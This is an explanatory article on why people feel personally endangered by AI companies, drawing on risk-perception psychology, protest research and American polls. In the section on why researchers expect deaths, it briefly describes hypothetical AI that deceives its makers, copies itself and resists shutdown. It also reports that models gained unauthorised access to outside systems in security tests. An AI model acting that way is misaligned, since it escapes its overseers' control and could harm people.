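# Feeling personally endangered by AI companies: effects on risk judgement, political action and support for drastic measures

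## What it means to feel threatened by an AI company

Some people regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger that a few identifiable companies are imposing on them and their families. They mostly have in mind the frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others), which build the most capable general AI systems. This feeling has appeared in opinion surveys, protests and, rarely, criminal cases. Most of the evidence is American and dates from 2025 and 2026.

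In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, an activist on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, said that "none of these companies have a right to do what they're doing" and that they were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives", as Wilkins reported in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*.

Reichstadter was making three claims: that he was in danger, that particular companies were knowingly causing it, and that they had no right to. A person can hold one of these without the others. Someone may expect AI to do great harm and blame nobody in particular, or blame the race between companies and countries more than any firm in it. Someone else may agree that Anthropic is creating a danger and still think the work justified, because the benefits are large or because a less careful rival would otherwise build the technology first.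 Evidence about the size of the risk helps to establish whether Reichstadter was in danger, but whether anyone had a right to expose him to it also depends on what people owe each other and on whether anybody asked him.

*Perceived personal threat* is a person's sense that they or those close to them are in danger, however large the danger actually is. *Societal concern* is worry about harm to a country or to humanity, which survey researchers measure with separate questions. A *risk estimate* is a judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, and it can come with almost any emotion or none. Elon Musk, who controls the company behind the Grok models, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%. Yet in July 2025 he said that even if things went badly "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (quoted in Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). People who expect human extinction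 within their own lifetime should logically expect to die in it, but they do not always feel personally threatened.

### Harm from the product, and harm aimed at critics

The phrase "threatened by an AI company" covers two different complaints. The more common one is about what the companies build, and death is only the most extreme harm people fear from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and Axios also described parents who worry that chatbot companions will encourage their children towards suicide. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* quotes Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who joined Reichstadter on the pavement, as speaking of "a horrible threat" and then listing lost jobs, data privacy and the energy that data centres use. Someone who answers yes when a pollster asks whether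 AI will harm "you personally" may have any of these harms in mind, and does not necessarily fear extinction.

The other complaint is that a company has acted against someone for criticising it. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts that OpenAI sent a sheriff to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported SB 53, a California bill that imposes transparency requirements on AI companies. The sheriff was there to deliver a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in an inquiry into whether Musk was directing or influencing nonprofits. A critic can feel threatened by such a visit without having any opinion about superintelligence. They worry about lawyers, costs and intimidation that the company has deliberately directed at them, whereas people who fear the technology itself seldom think anyone at the company wishes them harm.

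### What the companies are building, and why some researchers expect deaths

The frontier companies are trying to build what the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas. Superintelligence is the stage after AGI, a system well above human ability. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", possibly within two years, and that disaster was plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor.

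Researchers who fear that AI could cause mass death describe two main routes. The first is that AI makes it much easier for people to design a biological weapon or to cripple power and water systems. The second is that people lose control of the AI. In the usual account, a company uses its systems to help build better ones, which then help build better ones still. This is called recursive self-improvement. At some point the systems become too capable for their makers to understand or contain. If such a system has aims that differ from its makers', it may deceive them, copy itself elsewhere and resist being shut down, and it could then attack infrastructure or develop weapons.

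The argument depends on the lack of a method that researchers trust for aligning AI systems much cleverer than themselves. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that developers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI's head of alignment and now on its board, expects that without more robust alignment people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and "if that happens then most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

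Other specialists doubt that any of this is close or likely. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing sceptic, calls an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of its time incapable of causing a loss of human control. Even Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, stressed that current models still posed a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The fear is mostly of systems that do not yet exist, but current ones give it some basis. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026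 that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

### What company leaders have said about the danger

Several heads of frontier AI companies have said in public that their product might end humanity, which is the basis for Reichstadter's word "consciously". This openness is unusual, since oil and tobacco executives spent decades playing down the harm their products did. Reichstadter told The SF Standard that Anthropic was building technology that its own chief executive "acknowledges puts my life at risk, my children's lives".

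The warnings predate the companies' commercial success. Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer collected these remarks in April 2026, after Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

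By June 2025 Amodei had publicly estimated p(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, at 10% to 25%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called himself an optimist that year but conceded that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". On 17 September 2025, the month of Reichstadter's protest, Amodei told a conference in Washington that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well".

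Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than everyone dying. Some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of human control. Journalists have reported Amodei's range sometimes as the chance that AI destroys humanity and sometimes as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. A parent who reads "25%" as the chance that her children will be killed is therefore assuming a higher risk of death than Amodei has clearly stated.

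Altman has been less willing to give odds, and his tone has varied. In April 2026, after an attack on his home, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" (Semafor, *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI*, 2026). In July he said that AI probably would not kill everyone but declined to put a number on it (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). By September he was saying that progress "could go very badly" if humans lost control of AI, or if one person, company or country used it to gain enormous power over everyone else (Scribner, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, 2026). In the same interview, summarised in Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026), he said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stop development if he had to, whatever his investors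 thought.

This talk also reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger, still employed at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Within days Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and warned that in six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). On 26 October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. In more than 90 pages of risk factors, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and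 acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Some observers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing ahead of the share sale. Whether or not leaders' warnings are good evidence of danger, they change what people can accuse a company of. Someone harmed by a company that had denied all risk could accuse it of carelessness or lying, but people can accuse a company whose chief executive has named the risk and carried on of choosing to take it. The companies' answer, which Coxon and Marks both described without endorsing, is that if they stopped, less responsible competitors would build the same thing. With this answer, the companies respond to the charge that they have no right to do what they are doing, but concede most of the rest of the accusation.

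### Responses, from regulation to violence

People who accept that the danger is serious want very different things done about it. Regulation is at the mild end. According to Good Morning America, Amodei himself wrote in June 2026 that government should have the "power to block or deter deployment" of a model whose risks are unacceptable in light of outside assessment. Calls to slow down go a little further. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

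Pauses and bans are the next most drastic measures. Pause AI, a campaign group, holds that nobody should build superintelligence until they can do it safely. Stop AI, which Reichstadter co-founded in 2024, considers it too dangerous ever to build, as he explained in the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Some activists go further and use *civil disobedience*, which is open, non-violent law-breaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. Before his hunger strike, Reichstadter had been arrested for barricading OpenAI's doors. Violence is the most extreme measure. The man arrested in April 2026 on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house had recently written that he feared AI would cause human extinction.

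"Drastic action" can mean any response well beyond ordinary regulation, so the phrase is of little use unless the speaker specifies a legal ban, civil disobedience or violence. Supporting one does not imply supporting another. Pause AI and Stop AI share most of their beliefs about the danger, but Pause AI explicitly rejects law-breaking, and Holly Elmore, who runs its American organisation, told Fortune (2026) that she "kicked them out", referring to Stop AI's two founders, over this point. The responses also can't be ranked on a single scale, because a ban is a demand and civil disobedience is a way of pressing one, and the two vary independently. A voter can want superintelligence outlawed for ever and only write to a senator, while Reichstadter used a drastic tactic for a modest demand in 2022, when he went without food for two weeks to get a county mayor to declare a climate emergency.

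Many people who hold strong views never act on them. *Mobilisation* is the step from holding an opinion to acting on it by voting, donating, organising or protesting. It may depend partly on *efficacy*, the belief that an available action would work and that one is able to take it. A Platformer column applied this idea to violence, arguing that people who think they can rein in AI companies through votes and laws "will be much less likely to turn to violence". This is a reasonable conjecture, but the column offered no data for it. The column also called the recent attacks morally wrong and useless, and asked whether non-violent panic was only to be expected, given what the chief executives had told the public.

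### Feeling endangered and being endangered

How threatened people feel doesn't measure how much danger they are in. A nervous passenger and a sleeping one on the same flight face the same chance of a crash. Flying on a scheduled airline is much safer per mile than driving, yet many people who are calm on the drive to the airport are afraid at take-off. Their fear is real, with causes that a psychologist can study and effects such as leading some people to drive instead, which is riskier. People can also be in danger without feeling threatened, like a family asleep in a house that is filling with carbon monoxide.

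Perceived threat and actual risk are also separate for AI. Anyone can check a passenger's fear of flying against decades of flights and accidents, but no such record exists for superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has said 10% to 20%, and he told CNN that anybody who offers such figures "is really just making a wild guess".

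Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company did not yet know how to make it safe. Nobody would board after hearing that, so the comparison explains well why the researchers' numbers alarmed people in September 2026. But it also changes what the number means, because an aircraft engineer's estimate would normally rest on tests and failure rates, while an AI researcher's can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about something without precedent. That uncertainty is no reason to treat the risk as small, but it does mean that Reichstadter's fear, unlike a nervous passenger's, cannot be checked against an accident record.

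## What psychology predicts when a danger feels personal and has someone to blame

Psychologists developed most of their theories of threat by studying other dangers, such as nuclear power, terrorism, smoking and AIDS. Applying these theories to AI companies means extrapolating, sometimes a long way. The theories also disagree, particularly about the effects of anger and about how people react when they see no way to escape a danger.

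### Dread, control and choice

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with the benefits people got from them. He concluded that people would accept roughly a thousand times more risk from something they chose to do, such as skiing, than from something others imposed on them, such as power generation.

Starr had inferred this from statistics. In the 1970s a group of psychologists in Oregon, including Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, asked people directly. Students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a community club and professional risk assessors judged how risky thirty activities and technologies were. They also rated each on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of the scale on nearly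 all nine. The students and the League members ranked it the riskiest of the thirty, whereas the experts ranked it twentieth. The prospect of a disaster explained some of the laypeople's answers, but not all. They believed that nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year.

Slovic later studied a longer list of 81 hazards and found that their characteristics fell into two clusters. *Dread risk* covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and capable of killing many people at once. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that seem new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread mattered more to people's judgements. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

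Superintelligence, as its critics describe it, has almost all of these features. People who picture it should therefore rate AI as very risky and want strict rules, even if they think AI has killed hardly anyone so far. A chatbot, by contrast, is familiar, used by choice and easy to close. Companies such as OpenAI make chatbots and are also trying to build superintelligence, so how dangerous people think these companies are should depend a good deal on which of the two comes to mind.

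It is harder to say how much voluntariness matters by itself. Hazards that people don't choose also tend to be ones they can't control and that kill many people at once, so comparing real hazards cannot easily separate these features. Guido Reichstadter's objection that the companies have no right to do this doesn't depend on the answer.

### Judging a risk by how it feels

Slovic and several colleagues later proposed that a mental shortcut they called the *affect heuristic* could explain such judgements. People judge how risky something is partly by whether they like it. If they like it, they judge the risk low and the benefit high, and if they dislike it, they do the reverse. In reality, though, risk and benefit tend to go together, because few people would accept a technology that was both dangerous and useless.

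Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two co-authors tested the idea in experiments published in 2000. When participants had less time to reason before answering, their ratings of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed. In another experiment, participants learned about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Many also changed their view of the side they had learned nothing about.

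A mood caused by something unrelated to the risk can have a similar effect. *Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) describes a 1983 experiment in which Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had participants read newspaper stories that put them in a good or a bad mood. The participants then estimated how many people die each year of causes such as heart attacks. Those in a bad mood gave higher numbers.

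AI executives tell the public that their technology could bring enormous benefits and could also kill everyone. The affect heuristic predicts that many people will struggle to believe both and will come to see AI as mostly good or mostly bad. It also predicts that unrelated grievances will raise people's estimates of extinction risk. Someone who loses a job to an AI system, or who dislikes Sam Altman, may come to think human extinction more likely, although neither the job loss nor the dislike is much evidence about superintelligence.

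### Why fear and anger might have opposite effects

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that fear and anger should affect risk judgements differently, although the simplest reading of the mood experiments is that both, being unpleasant, make people more pessimistic. The two emotions come with different beliefs about the world. Fear goes with uncertainty and a sense that circumstances are in control. Anger goes with feeling certain about what happened, believing that a person caused it, and holding someone else responsible. Their *appraisal-tendency* theory holds that people carry these beliefs over to later events, so a frightened person keeps finding the world unpredictable and judges it dangerous, while an angry person keeps finding it predictable and under human control and judges it safer.

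In their first test, Lerner and Keltner measured how prone 97 Californian undergraduates were to fear and anger. They told the students that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the annual deaths from twelve other causes, such as brain cancer and floods. Students more prone to fear gave higher estimates, and those more prone to anger gave lower ones once the researchers had separated the two emotions statistically. The result for anger only just reached the usual threshold of significance.

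*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes a much larger test that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Between 10 and 29 November that year, a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 answered a survey at home through internet-connected televisions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an anger, fear or sadness group. Participants wrote about what in the attacks made them feel that emotion, then saw a picture and heard an audio clip chosen to strengthen it. The anger group's material was about people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, the fear group's was about the threat of anthrax and bioterrorism, and the sadness group's was about a pregnant widow whose husband had died in the World Trade Center. Everyone then estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each of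 eight events would happen to them within a year, and did the same for the average American. Five of the events were related to terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were ordinary risks, such as catching flu.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), by Lerner, Fischhoff and two colleagues, reported that fear raised people's risk estimates and their plans to take precautions, while anger lowered both. The pattern held whether the researchers induced the emotion or people already felt it. Men gave lower risk estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60% to 80% of the gap.

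Carpenter (2003), in *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*, reported that anger increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fear led people to favour more conciliatory foreign policies. Angry people were also more optimistic that further attacks could be prevented. In a related national experiment, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff (*Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*) primed some Americans to feel angry about the attacks and others to feel sad. The angry group offered more causal explanations for the attacks than the sad group.

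If this holds for AI, people who are sure that a few executives are knowingly creating the danger should give a *lower* estimate of the risk than people who see AI as a force that nobody controls, because the first group has the beliefs that go with anger. Angry people should also be more drawn to punishment, such as fines or prosecutions, and frightened people to precautions or perhaps an agreement with China. The prediction about policy rests only on an analogy, since deporting people and prosecuting executives have little in common except that both are punitive.

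### How well the prediction about anger has held up

The 2001 experiment had no neutral group, so it shows that frightened people gave higher estimates than angry ones, but not how much of the gap came from fear raising estimates and how much from anger lowering them. The fear group had also just heard a warning about bioterrorism, and the information in it could have raised their estimates apart from any fear it caused. The information can't explain the whole gap, though, because Carpenter reported that fear also made people more pessimistic about being hurt or dying from causes unrelated to terrorism.

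A recent replication raises a more serious problem. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's early studies in a preregistered study of 780 Americans. Participants rated how likely 23 events were to happen to them, compared with others of the same age and sex. With the other emotions held constant, fearful people were more pessimistic overall and angry people more optimistic, as the theory predicts.

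But angry people were optimistic only about good events, such as a doubled income or a wealthy spouse. For bad events, such as cancer or a car accident, Lu and colleagues found that anger went with pessimism, just as fear did. That fits the older view that any bad feeling makes bad outcomes seem more likely. Chambers (2024) titled the record of the replication's peer review *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

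Human extinction is an extremely bad event, so on this evidence anger at AI companies could well go with higher estimates of its likelihood. The replication doesn't settle this, because it measured people's general temperaments and left out the one early study that induced emotions. Its questions also had people compare their own chances with their peers', which makes little sense for extinction. The claim that fear raises risk estimates is better supported, since it held for both good and bad events.

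People also seldom feel only one of these emotions. In the replication, people prone to anger tended to be prone to fear as well, with a correlation of 0.54 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Before Lu and colleagues adjusted for the other emotions, the angrier participants were slightly *less* optimistic overall. If a poll finds that people angry at AI companies give high risk estimates, the reason may be that they are also afraid. The high estimates could also cause the anger, since someone who already thinks that Anthropic might kill her children has an obvious reason to be angry with it.

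Lerner and Keltner also expected the effect of anger to fade once someone had dealt with its cause. In one experiment they cite, people who had become angry about a crime later judged unrelated cases more harshly, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality. If anger at AI companies works the same way, people should carry it into other judgements for as long as they think the companies are getting away with something. A court ruling or a binding law might calm them even if the technology stayed just as dangerous.

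### A danger to me and a danger to everyone

In 1984 Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook argued that people judge risk to themselves and risk to society separately, and that different kinds of information change each judgement. A news report about burglaries may convince viewers that crime is a serious national problem without convincing them that anyone will break into their own house. They are much more likely to believe that if they or their next-door neighbours have been burgled. Tyler and Cook called the media's effect *impersonal impact* because it is mainly on beliefs about the world outside one's own life.

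In the November 2001 survey, Fischhoff and colleagues similarly found that people living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave higher estimates of their own risk from terrorism than people further away, but both groups gave about the same estimates of the average American's risk. The effect of distance was small (a correlation of about 0.1), and it appeared among men, adults, white people and Republicans but not among women, teenagers, black or Hispanic people, or those with other political loyalties. Overall, respondents also thought they were safer than the average American, and hundreds of studies of other risks have found the same tendency.

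News about AI should therefore raise concern about society more than it raises perceived personal threat. Someone who read Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 might well have decided that AI was a grave problem for the world and still felt safe. Perceived personal threat should depend more on experience, such as a layoff or a child's unhealthy attachment to a chatbot.

Extinction leaves no room for being safer than average. A person can coherently believe that AI will destroy most jobs but not theirs, but if they believe it will kill everyone next year, they must expect to die too. Judgements of personal and societal risk should therefore match when people reason them through, but Tyler and Cook's work gives no reason to expect that most people do. Activists who speak of "my life, my family's life" are asking their listeners to connect the two risks.

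### When fear leads to action and when it leads to denial

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, set out the *extended parallel process model* in 1992 to explain why frightening health messages sometimes worked and sometimes did nothing. It describes two judgements that people make in sequence:

1. People first judge the threat: how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
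2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge their efficacy against it.

The more threatened people feel, the more strongly they react, but how they react depends on whether they think they can do something effective about the danger (efficacy). When they think they can, they try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. When they see nothing useful to do, they control their fear instead by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

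The model predicts that when a warning of extinction from AI offers no practical remedy, many of the people it frightens will stop listening, and some will call it hype. People who dismiss a company's warning as marketing may be defending themselves against fear in this way or making a sensible judgement about a firm with shares to sell, and the dismissal alone doesn't show which.

The best evidence supports half of Witte's model. *Appealing to fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled 248 independent samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants in all. Messages designed to frighten had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which means that the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of those in the comparison groups. As Witte's model predicts, messages that also told people what they could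 do worked about twice as well as those that didn't. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which frightening people backfired, and even messages without such advice had a positive effect on average.

Another meta-analysis, *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014), looked at experiments that made people feel more at risk. The effects were similar, at 0.31 standard deviations on intentions and 0.23 on behaviour. They were much larger, at 0.98 and 0.45, when an experiment also raised people's confidence that the action would work and that they could do it. Even then, the effect on behaviour was less than half the effect on intentions, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people whether they would protest.

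Most of these experiments concerned health. A smoker can lower her risk of cancer on her own by quitting, but lowering the risk of extinction depends on governments, companies and many other people. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages worked better when they asked for a single act rather than a repeated one. If that carries over to AI, warnings should be better at getting people to sign a petition than to campaign for years.

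### What brings people to a protest

Witte's model concerns individuals protecting themselves. To study how groups act together, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results from earlier research in three meta-analyses in 2008. People were more willing to take part in collective action when they thought their group had suffered an injustice, believed the group could achieve something by acting, or identified with the group. Each factor had a medium-sized effect, with a correlation of around 0.35.

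Feeling an injustice, usually as anger, mattered more than just judging something to be unfair. Belonging to a politicised group, such as a trade union or an environmental movement, mattered more than belonging to a social category such as women or students. Van Zomeren and his colleagues also made identity central to their model, because people who identify with a group are more likely both to feel wrongs done to it and to believe that it can win.

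Feeling personally endangered isn't one of the three ingredients, though it could contribute by making someone feel wronged. A woman who is terrified of AI has no particular reason to join a march unless she also thinks that somebody is wronging people like her and that marching might help. Blaming a company supplies the sense of injustice, which gives campaigners a motive to name companies and executives instead of talking about technology in general.

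Group identity is the difficult part for a movement against AI. If AI threatens everyone, the wronged group is humanity, and few people go to political meetings because they identify with humanity as a whole. The theory therefore suggests that protesters will come mainly from narrower groups that already exist or that organisers have built, such as Pause AI, or from people who have lost work to AI. Many of the studies behind these correlations also measured whether people said they would act, which is easier than acting.

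### Why a personal stake often matters less than it should

Political scientists have repeatedly found only a weak link between whether a policy would protect people and whether they support it. In 1980 David Sears and colleagues used a survey from the 1976 American presidential election to compare people's circumstances with their views on jobs, health insurance, school busing and crime. The unemployed were hardly more likely than others to want the government to guarantee jobs, and people without health insurance were hardly more likely to want a national scheme. Party loyalty, ideology and racial attitudes predicted people's views much better than their circumstances did.

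This may be partly because one person's opinion has almost no effect on policy, so people lose little by letting their values decide. Sears and others found exceptions where the stakes were large and obvious. For example, homeowners facing high property taxes supported tax cuts, and smokers opposed smoking bans.

The draft lottery of 1969 is a closer parallel to a threat of death. The American government drew birth dates at random to decide which young men it would call up first for the Vietnam War. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker showed in 2011 that college-bound men with numbers likely to be called became more opposed to the war and more liberal than those with safe numbers. Traces of the difference remained in the 1990s. Because the numbers were random, the men's earlier opinions cannot explain the result.

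The danger from AI is as large as that of the draft but much less clear. A man with a low lottery number knew that he was at risk, who had put him there and which policy would end it, while someone who has read that AI might kill everyone is less certain of all three. On this evidence, perceived personal threat should add little to how well politics and concern for society already predict support for a ban, unless the threat becomes much more concrete. One reason to doubt this is that Sears and his colleagues mostly measured circumstances, such as being out of work. Someone who *feels* endangered has already connected the danger with their own life, and many of the unemployed people in those surveys may not have made that connection.

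### Radical opinions and radical acts

Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study terrorism, argue that researchers should distinguish extreme opinions from extreme actions. In 2017 they described each as a pyramid. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about a cause. Above them are sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top a few who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and those who break the law, to those who kill civilians.

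People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in one doesn't imply a high place in the other. Almost no one who thinks violence is justified ever commits it. Some people who commit violence had no extreme opinions beforehand and got involved through a friend, a private grievance or a wish for excitement and status.

A survey on whether violence against AI companies is justified can give some idea of how much sympathy an attacker might find, but it would be close to useless for identifying one. Suppose 2% of America's roughly 260 million adults told a pollster that such violence was justified. That would be more than five million people. If ten of them attacked someone in a year, more than 99.999% of the people who held that opinion would have attacked no one.

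Nicole Tausch and colleagues (2011) examined why people who want change choose different tactics, in studies of German students protesting against tuition fees, Muslims in India and Muslims in Britain. Anger was mainly associated with legal protest. Support for violence and other extreme tactics was associated with contempt, which involves giving up on the other side as beyond persuasion, and with little belief that they could bring about change. The researchers suggested that people who think ordinary politics is hopeless may feel they have nothing to lose. This gives some support to the Platformer column's conjecture that faith in votes and laws discourages violence. However, the studies measured what people supported or said they would do, so McCauley and Moskalenko's warning applies to them too.

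### Two people with the same estimate

Two hypothetical people, Ellen and Joe, both put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2050 at 10%. Ellen blames the executives of a few companies, thinks Congress could stop them and knows of a campaign group that meets near her home. Joe sees an uncontrolled race between companies and countries, and thinks nobody can change how it ends. A pollster who asked only for their risk estimates would record the same answer for both.

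The theories make different predictions about whether they will stay that way. Ellen has the beliefs that go with anger, so Lerner and Keltner would expect her estimate to fall, whereas the affect heuristic predicts that her dislike of the executives will raise it. The replication's result for bad events supports the affect heuristic. Joe is more likely to be afraid, which should raise his estimate. But he also fits Witte's description of people who are frightened and have no remedy, and who protect themselves by denying the danger. Next year he may tell the pollster 20%, or he may say 1% and avoid the subject. Both could happen in turn, if his fear grows until he can't stand it and he then stops thinking about AI.

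The theories mostly agree about ordinary political action. Ellen thinks that somebody is wronging her, believes that protest can work and has a group to join, so she is much more likely than Joe to write to her senator or go to a march. Joe might still tell a pollster that he wants superintelligence banned, since saying so takes no effort. The research on self-interest suggests that his answer will depend more on his general politics than on his fear of dying.

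Suppose that Congress rejects the bill Ellen has spent two years supporting. She still blames the same executives, but she no longer believes that the law will stop them. Witte's model predicts that she will become more like Joe and withdraw, while van Zomeren's allows that loyalty to her group may keep her going to meetings. Tausch and colleagues' work suggests that she may become more willing to accept illegal tactics, especially if her anger has turned into contempt. By McCauley and Moskalenko's account, she would almost certainly never commit sabotage, even if she came to think it justified. These predictions are compatible if most people in Ellen's position withdraw and a very few become more extreme. We could then learn almost nothing about those few from the average response.

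## How many people feel personally endangered, and by whom

Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook's work suggests that news about AI should make people worry more for society than for themselves, and American surveys mostly show this pattern. In early 2026, between 30% and 55% of Americans told pollsters that AI was harming or would harm their own lives, depending on the wording of the question. None of the pollsters asked respondents whether an AI company was endangering them, so we can only guess how many people feel as Guido Reichstadter does.

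### Worry about society and worry about oneself

In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes free tools for better reasoning, recruited 403 Americans online and asked how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. For their own lives, 35% chose one of the two highest levels of concern and 36% chose one of the two lowest. For society, the figures were 55% and 21%.

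The same people answered both questions, so the researchers could compare each person's answers. In *Study Report*, Travis M. reports that 43% were more concerned about society than about their own lives. Only 2.4%, or about ten people, were more concerned about themselves, and 54% gave the same answer to both questions. The average gap was about a tenth of the scale.

Participants then rated sixteen specific concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest and superintelligence ranked thirteenth, although many of the ratings were too close to rank reliably. A random half read a longer description of each concern, and the one for superintelligence mentioned "the end of all life on earth". Their average concern was barely higher than that of participants who read one-sentence definitions, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. People who worried about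 one of the sixteen also tended to worry about the others. This would fit the affect heuristic if many people were reporting a general feeling about AI rather than weighing each danger separately.

The sample was small, and its members had signed up to take online studies. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a sample from Prolific, another recruitment platform, with a nationally representative one and found substantial differences, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex. The 55% and 35% may therefore differ noticeably from the national figures. An unusually anxious or calm sample is less likely to explain the imbalance between 43% and 2.4%, because it would shift both of a person's answers.

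A much larger survey also found a gap between the share of people who expect AI to harm society and the share who expect it to harm them personally. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults what impact AI would have over the next 20 years. 40% expected a negative impact on society and 31% a negative impact on "you, personally" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect each (48% and 37%), but the gap was about ten points in every age group.

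### How the wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac University has repeatedly asked random samples of Americans by telephone whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) to 55% in March 2026 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), a rise too large to be due to chance. The share expecting more good fell by four points, from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so most of the net shift towards expecting harm came from the undecided.

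Four weeks after Quinnipiac's March poll, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI helped or hurt various things, including their own personal lives. Only 30% said it hurt their lives, 26% said it helped and 43% said it made no difference (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). The gap between the polls is surely too large to be a month's change in opinion, and their questions differed. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm in the future, so someone who expected AI to affect them only slightly, but for the worse overall, would have chosen harm. Fox asked about the present and recorded "no difference" as an answer.

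| Survey | Question about the respondent | Other answers | Share expecting or reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 11% no opinion | 55% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Will its impact on you be positive or negative? | 27% equally positive and negative, 19% not sure | 31% |
| Balara, April 2026 | Does AI help or hurt your personal life? | 43% no difference | 30% |

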